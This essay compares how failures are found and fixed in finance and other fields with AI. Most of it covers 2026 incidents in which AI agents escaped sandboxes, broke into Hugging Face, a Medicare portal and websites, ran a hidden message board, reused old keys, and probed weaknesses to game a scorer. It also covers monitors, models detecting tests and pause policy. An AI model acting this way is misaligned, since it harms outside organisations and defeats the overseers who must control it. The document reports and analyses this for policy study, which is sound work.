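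Borrowing made the damage much worse. International rules let banks hold half as much capital against AAA securities as against other investment-grade ones, so when a rating was wrong, banks also had too little capital to absorb the losses. It seems most likely that cheap credit and bad incentives would have caused a costly housing crash anyway, and that the new securities hid its size and spread the losses.

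### What changed afterwards, and when

| Reform | Agreed or first used | Widely in force | Time since the downgrades of July 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stress tests, in which regulators estimate banks' losses in an imagined recession | February 2009 | First American results, May 2009 | 22 months |
| Central clearing, which puts a well-funded middleman between the two sides of a derivative | September 2009 | United States from March 2013, European Union from June 2016 | 68 and 107 months |
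| More and better bank capital (the Basel III rules) | 2010 | Main requirements phased in by January 2019 | 138 months |

Regulators agreed on most of the remedies within about three years but took longer to put them into force. Part of that delay was deliberate, because banks that had to raise capital at once might have cut lending during a recession. Rating agencies changed less. According to Insurance Journal, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 largely left issuers paying for ratings.

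The larger banks came through the shock of March 2020 well, though governments also gave the economy enormous support. Money market funds did worse. They had suffered a run in September 2008, after one fund's shares fell below the promised dollar, and despite new rules they needed help from the Federal Reserve again in 2020. Stress tests can miss risks that their designers don't anticipate. The Fed's severe scenario for 2022 assumed interest rates near zero, but in 2023 Silicon Valley Bank failed after rising rates reduced the value of its bonds. The bank wasn't yet subject to the tests, but the scenario would have missed its main problem.

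### Private credit and stablecoins

Private credit consists of loans that investment funds make directly to companies. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) put the market at over $2 trillion in 2024, and noted that it had never been through a severe downturn at that size. The loans rarely trade, so fund managers largely estimate their value themselves, and losses may take a long time to appear. In October 2025 the IMF warned about how much banks had lent to these funds and other lenders outside the banking system. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national regulators, reported in December that authorities had trouble identifying private credit in their statistics.

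A stablecoin is a digital token whose issuer promises to keep it worth a fixed amount, usually one dollar. The total in circulation grew from about $5 billion at the start of 2020 to around $300 billion in late 2025. The Bank for International Settlements argued in June 2025 that stablecoins fall short as money, and that a run could force issuers to quickly sell the government debt they hold. In October, the Financial Stability Board found that few countries had finished their stablecoin rules.

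Stablecoins promise a dollar on demand, as did the money market funds that failed to keep that promise in 2008. USDC, one of the largest stablecoins, briefly fell below 90 cents in March 2023 because part of its reserves was at Silicon Valley Bank. The episode was an early warning that did little damage, since the price recovered within days. Private credit resembles mortgage securities in its rapid growth and short record, but many of its funds lock up investors' money for years, which makes a sudden run less likely.

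### The products nobody investigates

According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Work of the Commission*, Congress told the commission to examine major institutions that had failed or would have failed without government help. The commission interviewed more than 700 witnesses, as HousingWire's *Commission finds financial crisis was avoidable* reports, and it could trace in detail how mortgage securities caused harm. But nobody holds an inquiry into a product that grew quickly without causing a crisis, as index funds did when they went from an oddity in the 1970s to holding trillions of dollars. A list of crises therefore can't show what share of fast-growing products turn out badly.

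Bankers made collateralised loan obligations in the same years as CDOs and with the same kind of tranches, but from loans to companies. Their prices fell steeply in 2008, but their AAA tranches did not default. Analysts had decades of data on corporate defaults, covering several recessions, and the pools mostly contained loans rather than tranches of other pools.

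## How quickly failures of AI systems are found and fixed

AI developers have far less time to study each product than analysts had to study company loans. The research group Epoch AI keeps a table of the most capable AI models, and the median record-holder up to June 2026 stayed at the top for about seven weeks. Around late May 2026, staff at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, noticed some of its AI agents getting round their restrictions. An agent is a model set up to act by itself, for instance to run code or search websites. OpenAI took about eight weeks to stop the agents, which by then had broken into another company's systems.

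### How often the models change

Seven weeks is the time between record-holders, which can be shorter than the time between one developer's models. If three developers took turns setting the record and each released a model every 21 weeks, the record would change hands every seven weeks, but each developer would still have 21 weeks to learn from one model before releasing the next. Some developers release models more often than that. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks later, on 22 September, according to 9to5Mac and Reuters. Neither the seven-week nor the three-week interval measures how much the models differ, and a new record-holder doesn't necessarily bring new hazards.

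Release dates also leave out models that never reach the public. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that one such model was behind most of the July break-in. The company had started training several of these research models in May and June. When failures happen during training or testing, the time between training runs matters more than the time between releases, but outsiders rarely know how long passes between runs.

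### Five incidents in 2026

In each of these incidents, agents reached outside systems without permission. Dashes mark steps whose dates are unclear.

| Systems reached | When | Developer noticed | Others told | Developer's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three organisations (Anthropic's agents) | From April | – | Public, 30 July | Paused some tests and training for several weeks |
| Outside systems (Google's agents) | May | – | Confirmed in September | – |
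| Australian Medicare portal (OpenAI's agent) | 18 June | 11 August | Australian government, 10 September | – |
| Hugging Face (OpenAI's agents) | 11–13 July | 19 July | Hugging Face, 20 July; public, 21 July | Stopped the tests, 19–20 July; shut down the models, 23–29 July |
| A public chatbot (OpenAI's agent) | 20 September | 15 minutes later | Public, about 25 September | Stopped the training run after about 2.5 hours |

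Anthropic's and Google's incidents happened during tests that staff had set up wrongly, but the Australian case began with an ordinary request. An agent looking for figures on public spending on medicines got into the portal and opened some private files along with public ones, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*. Australian officials said the agent had not accessed anyone's personal data. OpenAI found the incident 54 days later, while reviewing its models' past activity, and told the government 30 days after that.

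Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. In July OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, using isolated virtual computers called sandboxes. Agents that were stuck on their tasks got out of the sandboxes and into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July, according to a blog post by Dubach, and announced the attack three days later without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that it was the source of the attack.

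Hugging Face had stopped the attack six days before OpenAI noticed anything. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, commercial AI models wouldn't help with the investigation because their safeguards couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from an attacker. Hugging Face instead used a freely available Chinese model to reconstruct about 17,600 events.

### The warnings before the July break-in

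OpenAI had several earlier incidents to learn from. Its technical report describes an agent that needed a missing file during a training run on 12 May and left a note on an internal server asking other agents for it. Developers had meant to keep the agents apart, but other agents found the note, added their own, and began using the server as a message board. By 26 May agents had reached the internet, partly by using information from the board. An OpenAI team noticed both the message board and the internet access at about that time.

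On 27 June a security alert led staff to the message board again, but the staff on call decided that the tests could continue. Two weeks later, agents entered Hugging Face's production systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) counts the alert among several signs that OpenAI missed or didn't act on.

The agents then used the server so heavily that it failed on 4 July. Engineers rebuilt it, which happened to wipe the message board, and restarted the tests on 7 July. The leaders handling the repair did not know about the board or did not see why it mattered. Less than two days after the new server came online, agents were back on the internet, and later that day they had a new message board.

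The engineers had repaired the server but not the model. The agents that set up the new board came from a model trained while the old board existed. OpenAI later found that forbidden communication and probing for weaknesses had become more common during a training run that contributed to this model, and that the training had sometimes rewarded such probing. A model rewarded for getting around obstacles may get around the repair too, whereas an aircraft with a new valve seal has no tendency to recreate the old fault.

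What carries over from earlier models usually helps safety, but damage from old failures can also help new models to fail. On 19 July a different research model, from the same family as Astra, OpenAI's next major model, found keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain control of the server.

### Finding the causes

OpenAI published its explanation on 26 August, 38 days after its July alert. That was faster than a typical American air crash investigation, which takes 18 to 24 months, but OpenAI was investigating its own conduct and had complete records of much of what the agents did.

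One cause was the test itself, which included 198 tasks, out of 898, that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents rarely gave up, even when a task seemed impossible. OpenAI had also left out safeguards that it uses in its products, to measure what the models could do without them. In later tests, ChatGPT's normal instructions and controls made models over 100 times less likely to attack the computers around them.

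OpenAI also monitors the reasoning that models write out while working (their "chain of thought"), but it did not do so in these tests. It says its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be somewhat optimistic, since OpenAI improved its monitoring after learning what to look for.

Outsiders checked part of this account. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the AI safety group Redwood Research sent three researchers to OpenAI for a total of six days, without payment. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

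They also helped explain the motive. OpenAI's technical report says the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out a way to produce the answers within hours. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about the automatic scorer, which they wrongly believed would check how they had got their answers. A company that accepted only the simpler explanation might hide the solutions better but leave the incentive to deceive the scorer in place.

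The outside investigation, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), covered only 7 to 13 July, a period OpenAI chose. OpenAI could also remove confidential information, though the researchers say that, apart from what they noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They did not examine the earlier incidents, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned fixes. They could therefore describe much of what the agents did, but not explain why staff had let the tests continue on 27 June, which matters more for the feedback lag.

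### Pausing to catch up

When failures take a long time to find and fix, a developer can leave more time between changes. After the July break-in, OpenAI paused some training of models it meant to release and moved staff to security and safety work. Its largest planned training run was still on hold when it published its report. OpenAI later said it had restarted that run on 28 August, two days after the report was published.

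The incident of 20 September led OpenAI to pause training again. An agent in a training run was trying to identify the author of a blog post and reached an outside chatbot through a gap in the network's restrictions. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models* (2026) reports the pause alongside OpenAI's disclosure of separate incidents on federal websites, but TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) notes that OpenAI's own report links the pause to the chatbot incident.

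Training resumed on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying it had used teams of agents to try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape sandboxes and reach the internet, and OpenAI made repairs before restarting. This is the deliberate testing that Morone and Woodhouse recommended. It shows that even a short pause can be useful, and that the repairs made after July had left serious weaknesses.

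It is less clear whether 11 days was long enough. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research reported several more weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, which they had found in a trial review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed all the ones that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

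Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in late September that OpenAI had also dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Shelving a model protects the people who would have used it, but doesn't undo harm it may have caused in testing. Anthropic said in August that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused some riskier training for several weeks. Each pause slows only the company that makes it. OpenAI expects to have to pause again.

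### Whether the same failures came back

The order in which these incidents became public is misleading. The agent entered the Medicare portal in June, before the repairs, but Australians learned about it after OpenAI had announced them, so the incident is not evidence that the repairs failed.

The September incident is better evidence, since it happened after OpenAI had spent two months tightening its controls. An agent again reached the internet from a system meant to prevent it. The route was new, but the general failure was the one staff had seen in May. OpenAI then found earlier cases in which agents had used a similar route, and its monitors had not always treated those cases as seriously as OpenAI expected. Staff had also misread some alerts. When an agent failed to get the information it was looking for, they sometimes took this as a sign that it hadn't reached the internet.

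Detection was much faster this time. The monitor raised an alert about 15 minutes after the agent reached the chatbot, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for about two and a half hours. After the July break-in, OpenAI had introduced a rule that staff should pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. Perhaps this alert wasn't rated severe enough for the rule to apply. TechSpot reports that the kill switch failed. On 19 July, OpenAI had taken about five and a half hours from the first alert to begin stopping the tests, so its response had improved less than its detection.

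Faster detection may also be hard to sustain. Fortune (2026) reported that in OpenAI's tests, Astra's chain of thought revealed substantially less about possible misbehaviour than before. OpenAI relies heavily on reading that reasoning, and now requires such monitoring whenever its most capable models can use tools. If newer models reveal less, this detection method may carry over poorly, and a monitor that works well on one generation may miss more in the next.

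After a model took a series of steps to get round a security scanner, OpenAI paused internal use of the model and built evaluations from such incidents. These evaluations can show whether a later model repeats a known failure, but are less likely to reveal a new one.

### Reporting, investigation and the spread of fixes

Most of these incidents became known because a developer chose to disclose them, but researchers led by the Nightingale Collective uncovered the wiki incident. They found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a nearly abandoned German wiki for software developers, and reconstructed deleted pages from its edit history. A day after they published their report, OpenAI admitted that it had not disclosed the incident, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

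Outsiders can find such traces on public websites, but not inside a company's own network. Even on public sites, they may not know whose agents left the traces. The research group Transluce found agents misusing websites of the US Justice and Commerce Departments and of five states. However, The Insider's *OpenAI приостановила обучение новых ИИ-моделей после серии инцидентов* notes that some of the activity could not be clearly linked to OpenAI.

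Public collections such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor are useful for finding similar cases, but they depend largely on news reports, so they usually miss incidents that neither the developer nor the victim publicises. They also mostly miss mistakes that did no harm, which aviation's confidential reporting system collects. Their entries rarely include the logs and technical details that an investigator would need to find a cause.

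Reporting laws fill only part of this gap:

| Place | Deadline for developers of the most capable models | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Without undue delay; a voluntary code allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach | It is unclear how far the duty extends to research models that nobody sells |
| California | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury; deceiving the developer counts only if it materially raises the risk of catastrophe |
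| New York | 72 hours, from January 2027 | Not yet in force during these incidents |

Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune that the American transparency laws passed so far would not cover events like these. He campaigns for stricter rules, but his claim fits California's definition, since none of the known incidents injured anyone. Such a law would not cover many precursors, which are the least harmful failures to learn from. By late September OpenAI had introduced its own framework for tracking and disclosing incidents, along with six more reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour. This could provide many more precursors to study if the company keeps publishing them even when they are embarrassing.

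AI has no equivalent of the NTSB, with a right to the evidence after every serious accident. METR has called for independent inquiries that would trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and check whether the planned remedies address the causes. According to The Decoder, METR accepts that a full inquiry could take weeks or months, and suggests a narrower one to publish basic facts sooner. That is sensible, because a developer could train another model before a full inquiry ended. But investigators would need deep access to a company's records, and in August they had only the access OpenAI allowed.

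Fixes also have to reach other companies. OpenAI told the makers of its server software about the flaws its agents had used, so that other customers could benefit. During the September pause, OpenAI also found a dangerous flaw in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data. Brotli's developers had corrected the mistake in the source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but they had not released a new version, so the program's users went unprotected for months.

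Changes to training are harder to pass on, because a rival may train its models differently and may not want to reveal how. OpenAI (2026) said in August that models had also gone beyond their intended limits in tests by two outside partners. A shared standard for isolating such tests would help every developer, even if their models had little in common.

### Why there is no accident rate

The three OpenAI cases in the table took 54 days, eight days and 15 minutes to detect. These times do not establish a trend. OpenAI found the oldest case only because the Hugging Face break-in made it search its records, and an agent caught within minutes during training is very different from one that enters a foreign government's website unnoticed.

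Most of the detailed evidence also comes from OpenAI. This could mean that its agents misbehave more often, or that it searches harder for misbehavior and publishes more of what it finds. A developer that never looks at old records will appear to have few incidents.

Calculating an accident rate also requires a measure of exposure, and there is no agreed measure. It could be the number of agents started, the hours they run, the tasks they attempt or the actions they take. Each would favour a different kind of system. An agent that works for a week has far more chances to do damage than one that answers a single question.

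Even the number of failures is debatable. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents in the July tests, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face. Counting each of these as a separate failure gives a failure rate of a few per cent at most. But one could just as reasonably count a single accident, because the agents' message board turned one escape into a common-cause failure. Over 90% of the agents active on the board during the main part of the attack joined in.

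By late September, OpenAI had told dozens of organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and by late October it had told more than 100. The number may have risen only because its staff had reviewed more of the old records.

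## Whether lessons from other fields apply to AI

Nobody can calculate an accident rate for AI agents, so people who disagree about how fast to build AI argue from the records of different technologies. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, draw on the slow spread of electricity. OpenAI has defended the software industry's practice of releasing a product and learning from its users. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has cited aircraft inspections, bank supervisors and reactor control rods.

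### Learning from AI as it spreads

Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), distinguish how fast researchers improve AI from how fast people adopt it. Factory owners took decades to get much out of electric motors, because they first had to reorganise their factories. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly too, especially in work where mistakes are dangerous, which would leave time to correct problems. Like Wildavsky, they favour resilience. They oppose restricting advanced AI to a few trusted companies, partly because everybody would depend on the same few systems.

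They later clarified the limits of their claim. In a joint article with the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI quickly escapes human control, they agreed that AI would not be a normal technology if it matched people at nearly everything within a few years.

Slow adoption protects well against harms that come from relying on AI, such as wrong diagnoses in a hospital. It did not prevent the break-in at Hugging Face, because the agents broke in during OpenAI's own tests, before anyone had adopted them. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that Hugging Face showed resilience by cutting the agents off by itself.

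OpenAI's argument for gradual release also depends on having time to correct mistakes. In 2019 it held back GPT-2, a program that wrote text, for fear of misuse, and then published larger versions in stages over nine months. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that such caution suited a world in which powerful AI would arrive in one sudden step. The company now expects a series of increasingly useful systems and thinks the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one, so it expects much of what it learns to carry over.

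Miles Brundage, who once led OpenAI's policy research, accused the company of rewriting its history. Fortune (2025) reported his complaint that OpenAI was leaning towards releasing models unless somebody had incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that progress can be continuous in the usual forecasting sense of following the past trend and still be too fast for anyone to learn much between one system and the next.

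OpenAI had allowed for this in an earlier statement, promising to change its plans for continuous deployment significantly if the dangers came to outweigh the benefits. It was still defending the approach on 20 July 2026, the day it told Hugging Face that OpenAI agents were behind the break-in. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which OpenAI published that day, describes how limited use by employees revealed failures that earlier tests had missed, and concludes that this reinforced the value of gradual deployment. A model that OpenAI had never released carried out most of the break-in, so a more gradual public release could not have prevented it.

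By November OpenAI had added earlier review stages. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) requires a safety review before a model moves from isolated research to use by employees, and another before it is released to the public.

### The case for slowing down

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Its signatories included senior executives, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). Because each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, the signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, but they did not ask for the slowdown itself.

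Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wanted companies to slow the improvement of their models immediately, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because the Hugging Face agents could have done catastrophic damage if they had been more capable. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or cyberattacks. By 2026 researchers could learn plenty from models, and he believed an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

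Amodei wants researchers to study the failures of one generation of AI systems before they build the next. This is an argument for trial and error with more time between changes.

In November, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei proposed a law that would include a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model could help build its successors, except for safety work. Anthropic adopted a 14-day waiting period as an experiment. It also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks and used the time to find and fix over 18,000 security issues, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. That suggests the time was useful, although the count doesn't measure how serious the issues were.

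The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the 14-day wait absurdly short. He supposes that AI might need six more generations to reach a dangerous level once it can improve itself. Six 14-day waits would add at most 12 weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add a year to a year and a half, roughly what Amodei said he wanted. OpenAI took 38 days to publish an explanation of the July break-in, so a two-week wait would have ended long before anyone outside the company could learn from it.

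Governments have to decide whether to act before the evidence is complete. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which a large group of experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this an "evidence dilemma". Early rules may be useless or harmful, but people may be hurt before the evidence is conclusive. Collingridge described much the same problem with cars.

### The case against slowing down

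President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", according to *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, by the newsletter writer Alberto. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, saw Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold China back. Amodei wrote in November that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Even with a lead of that size, American companies could go through only a few waiting periods before Chinese ones caught up, unless China slowed down too.

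Others distrust the people who would set the pace. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objected that Amodei worries about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could switch it off, and that large companies would write rules to keep small ones out. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) takes its title from Le Pogam's verdict on the plan. Amodei would apply the law only to the most advanced developers, which partly answers the objection about small companies. The objection about officials is harder to answer, because regulators can misjudge a risk. The FAA let the 737 MAX keep flying after its own analysis predicted more crashes.

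Critics of the employees' letter also asked why the companies didn't stop on their own. The usual answer, as in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), is that they face a prisoner's dilemma. If each company gains by continuing while the others stop, all of them may continue even though they would all prefer to stop. Elon Musk thought research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could hold back what they had developed. Holding back a finished model protects its users, but not the people whose systems it might attack during training.

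Delay also does harm. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Opponents of slowing AI can ask how many other patients would die while researchers wait, as critics of the FDA do.

Some people reject the slowdown as too mild. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Congressman Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. A longer interval between errors helps little if the first serious error could be the last, as Bostrom argued about existential risks.

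### AI as software, aircraft, reactor and drug

A chatbot meets most of the conditions for trial and error about as well as a website does. Its developer can try a new version on a small share of users, monitor the results and restore the old version within hours. But trial and error also requires users and developers to recognise the errors. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, then withdrew it four days later. The update had done well in small trials because users liked being flattered. Some expert testers had felt that something was off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

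Repairs to AI models are also less certain than repairs to ordinary software. Programmers can often trace a crash to a line of code, as CrowdStrike's programmers did. In *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement*, Kumari reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, says developers largely grow models instead of designing them and can't fully explain how they work. A developer who trains a model to stop one unwanted behavior may not know what else the training has changed. Nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded, or undo an agent's theft of private files.

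Amodei prefers the comparison with aircraft. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, he argued for a government agency that could block dangerous models, and The Decoder reported that he used the FAA's technical inspections as his example. A new model, like a new cockpit, can surprise experienced users, and its logs can serve as flight recorders. But aircraft inspectors know what to test for from decades of crash investigations, and metal fatigue works the same way in every generation of aircraft. AI inspectors have a much shorter list of known failures, and new models arrive every few weeks.

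The reactor comparison is strongest on scale. Engineers could no longer count on the containment building once reactors grew, and OpenAI similarly concluded from the July break-in that it should not rely on sandboxes alone to contain its most capable models. AI companies also commit themselves before they have experience, ordering data centres years before they know what the models inside will be able to do. However, a company can quickly switch a data centre to a safer model, whereas a utility with a half-built reactor was stuck with its design. The financial commitment may be harder to undo, because a company with data centres to pay for needs new products to sell.

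Like drugs, AI products may do harm that appears late or that people blame on something else. A student who relies on a chatbot for years may learn less, and nobody will report it. A company could look for such effects with a control group, as drug companies do. But half of the boxed warnings and withdrawals that Lasser and colleagues studied took more than seven years to appear, and an AI model will probably have been replaced long before that. Researchers would then have to guess how much of what they found applied to the current model.

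### Features without a close parallel

Millions of people can use copies of one model, so one fault can affect them all. CrowdStrike's file and American mortgage securities also caused such common-cause failures. The usual remedies are to release in stages and avoid depending on a single product. A newer problem is that copies of a model, unlike faulty valves, can cooperate. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, shared what they had found.

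A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. Volkswagen's diesel cars did this in emissions tests, but only because engineers had programmed them to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. If a model behaves differently in tests, the rule of three no longer works, because a thousand tests without a failure would show only that the model is safe when tested.

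One response is to rely less on tests. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, agreed in November to examine whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company. Its assessors will look at what the training rewarded, whether models have attempted subversion during real work inside OpenAI, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. This is sensible, but monitoring may become harder if models' written reasoning keeps revealing less, as Astra's did.

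AI can also speed up its own development, which no aircraft has done. In November METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times. Optimists reply that AI can speed up safety research just as much. *Core Assumptions About AGI Development* treats this as a requirement, because fast progress would leave very little time to notice and react to problems.

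Some evidence supports the reply. Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct the attack, and OpenAI's agents found new security flaws during an 11-day pause. But AI can't speed up every part of the feedback lag. Suppose a developer needs 40 days to investigate and repair a failure, and another 20 to make decisions and watch the repaired system in use. If AI makes the investigation and repair four times as fast, the total falls from 60 days to 30, which is enough to keep up with a doubling in the pace of development. If the pace doubles again, the developer has to finish in 15 days, but the decisions and monitoring would still take 20 even if the investigation and repair were instant.

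OpenAI researcher Boaz Barak's plan for keeping AI under human control would need a cap on the rate of progress. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Being Against Handoverism* that Barak doesn't know a good way to set one.

### Safety measures borrowed from other fields

*Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities, pause if a model fails, and resume only once they reach certain safety thresholds. It describes four versions. Pauses could be voluntary, under public pressure, or developers could agree on them collectively. Developers could also hire the same auditor and all pause if any developer's model fails, or the law could require the tests and the pauses.

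| Measure | Who proposes it for AI | Evidence from other fields |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on the size of each step | Amodei | The 1973 limit on reactor size came too late to affect existing orders |
| A wait between generations | Amodei | Launch organisations learned better at a slower pace when the task was novel or a launch had just failed |
| Staged release | OpenAI | Works well for common faults in software; misses rare ones |
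| Independent investigation | METR, Amodei | Investigators found the causes of many air crashes, though fixes often came late |
| Pauses after failures | *Coordinated Pausing* | Grounding protected passengers before engineers had a fix |

Limiting how far a technology advances in each step requires a way to measure the advance. The Atomic Energy Commission could measure a reactor's heat in megawatts, but an AI model may be better than any human at one task and poor at the next. Amodei would stop models that pass certain capability thresholds unless safety has improved to match, and would have a qualified agency set the thresholds. He proposed no values himself, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's leaders also call for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people.

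A fixed waiting period is easier to enforce. It also avoids one fault of the FDA's deadlines, which pushed reviewers to finish by a certain day, because Amodei's 60 to 90 days would be a minimum that the agency could extend. Officials might still come to treat the last day as a deadline for approval, particularly if a company is losing money while it waits.

Independent investigation has the best record, but AI companies have so far allowed only a weaker form of it. Amodei wants outside evaluators to work inside each company with access like an employee's, and cites the supervisors who work inside banks. That precedent is awkward because large American banks already had resident examiners before the 2008 crisis. OpenAI began a trial with four research groups in November, and Apollo's team of six will spend four months there. Its members can't publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI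 formally confirms it or they can establish it independently, though they can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm it. An NTSB investigator, by contrast, doesn't need an airline's permission to report what its mechanics said. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, also by Mowshowitz, welcomes the trial but argues that it falls short of the access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

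The hard part of planning a pause is deciding in advance what should trigger it. Google's error budgets set a numerical threshold that teams know before anything goes wrong. The FAA had no such rule for the 737 MAX. OpenAI has paused several times after failures, but it chose when to stop and restart, and it was at a disadvantage because its rivals could carry on. A joint rule would remove that disadvantage. American companies may need the government's help to agree on one because, as Amodei acknowledges, some kinds of coordination between competitors are legally difficult.
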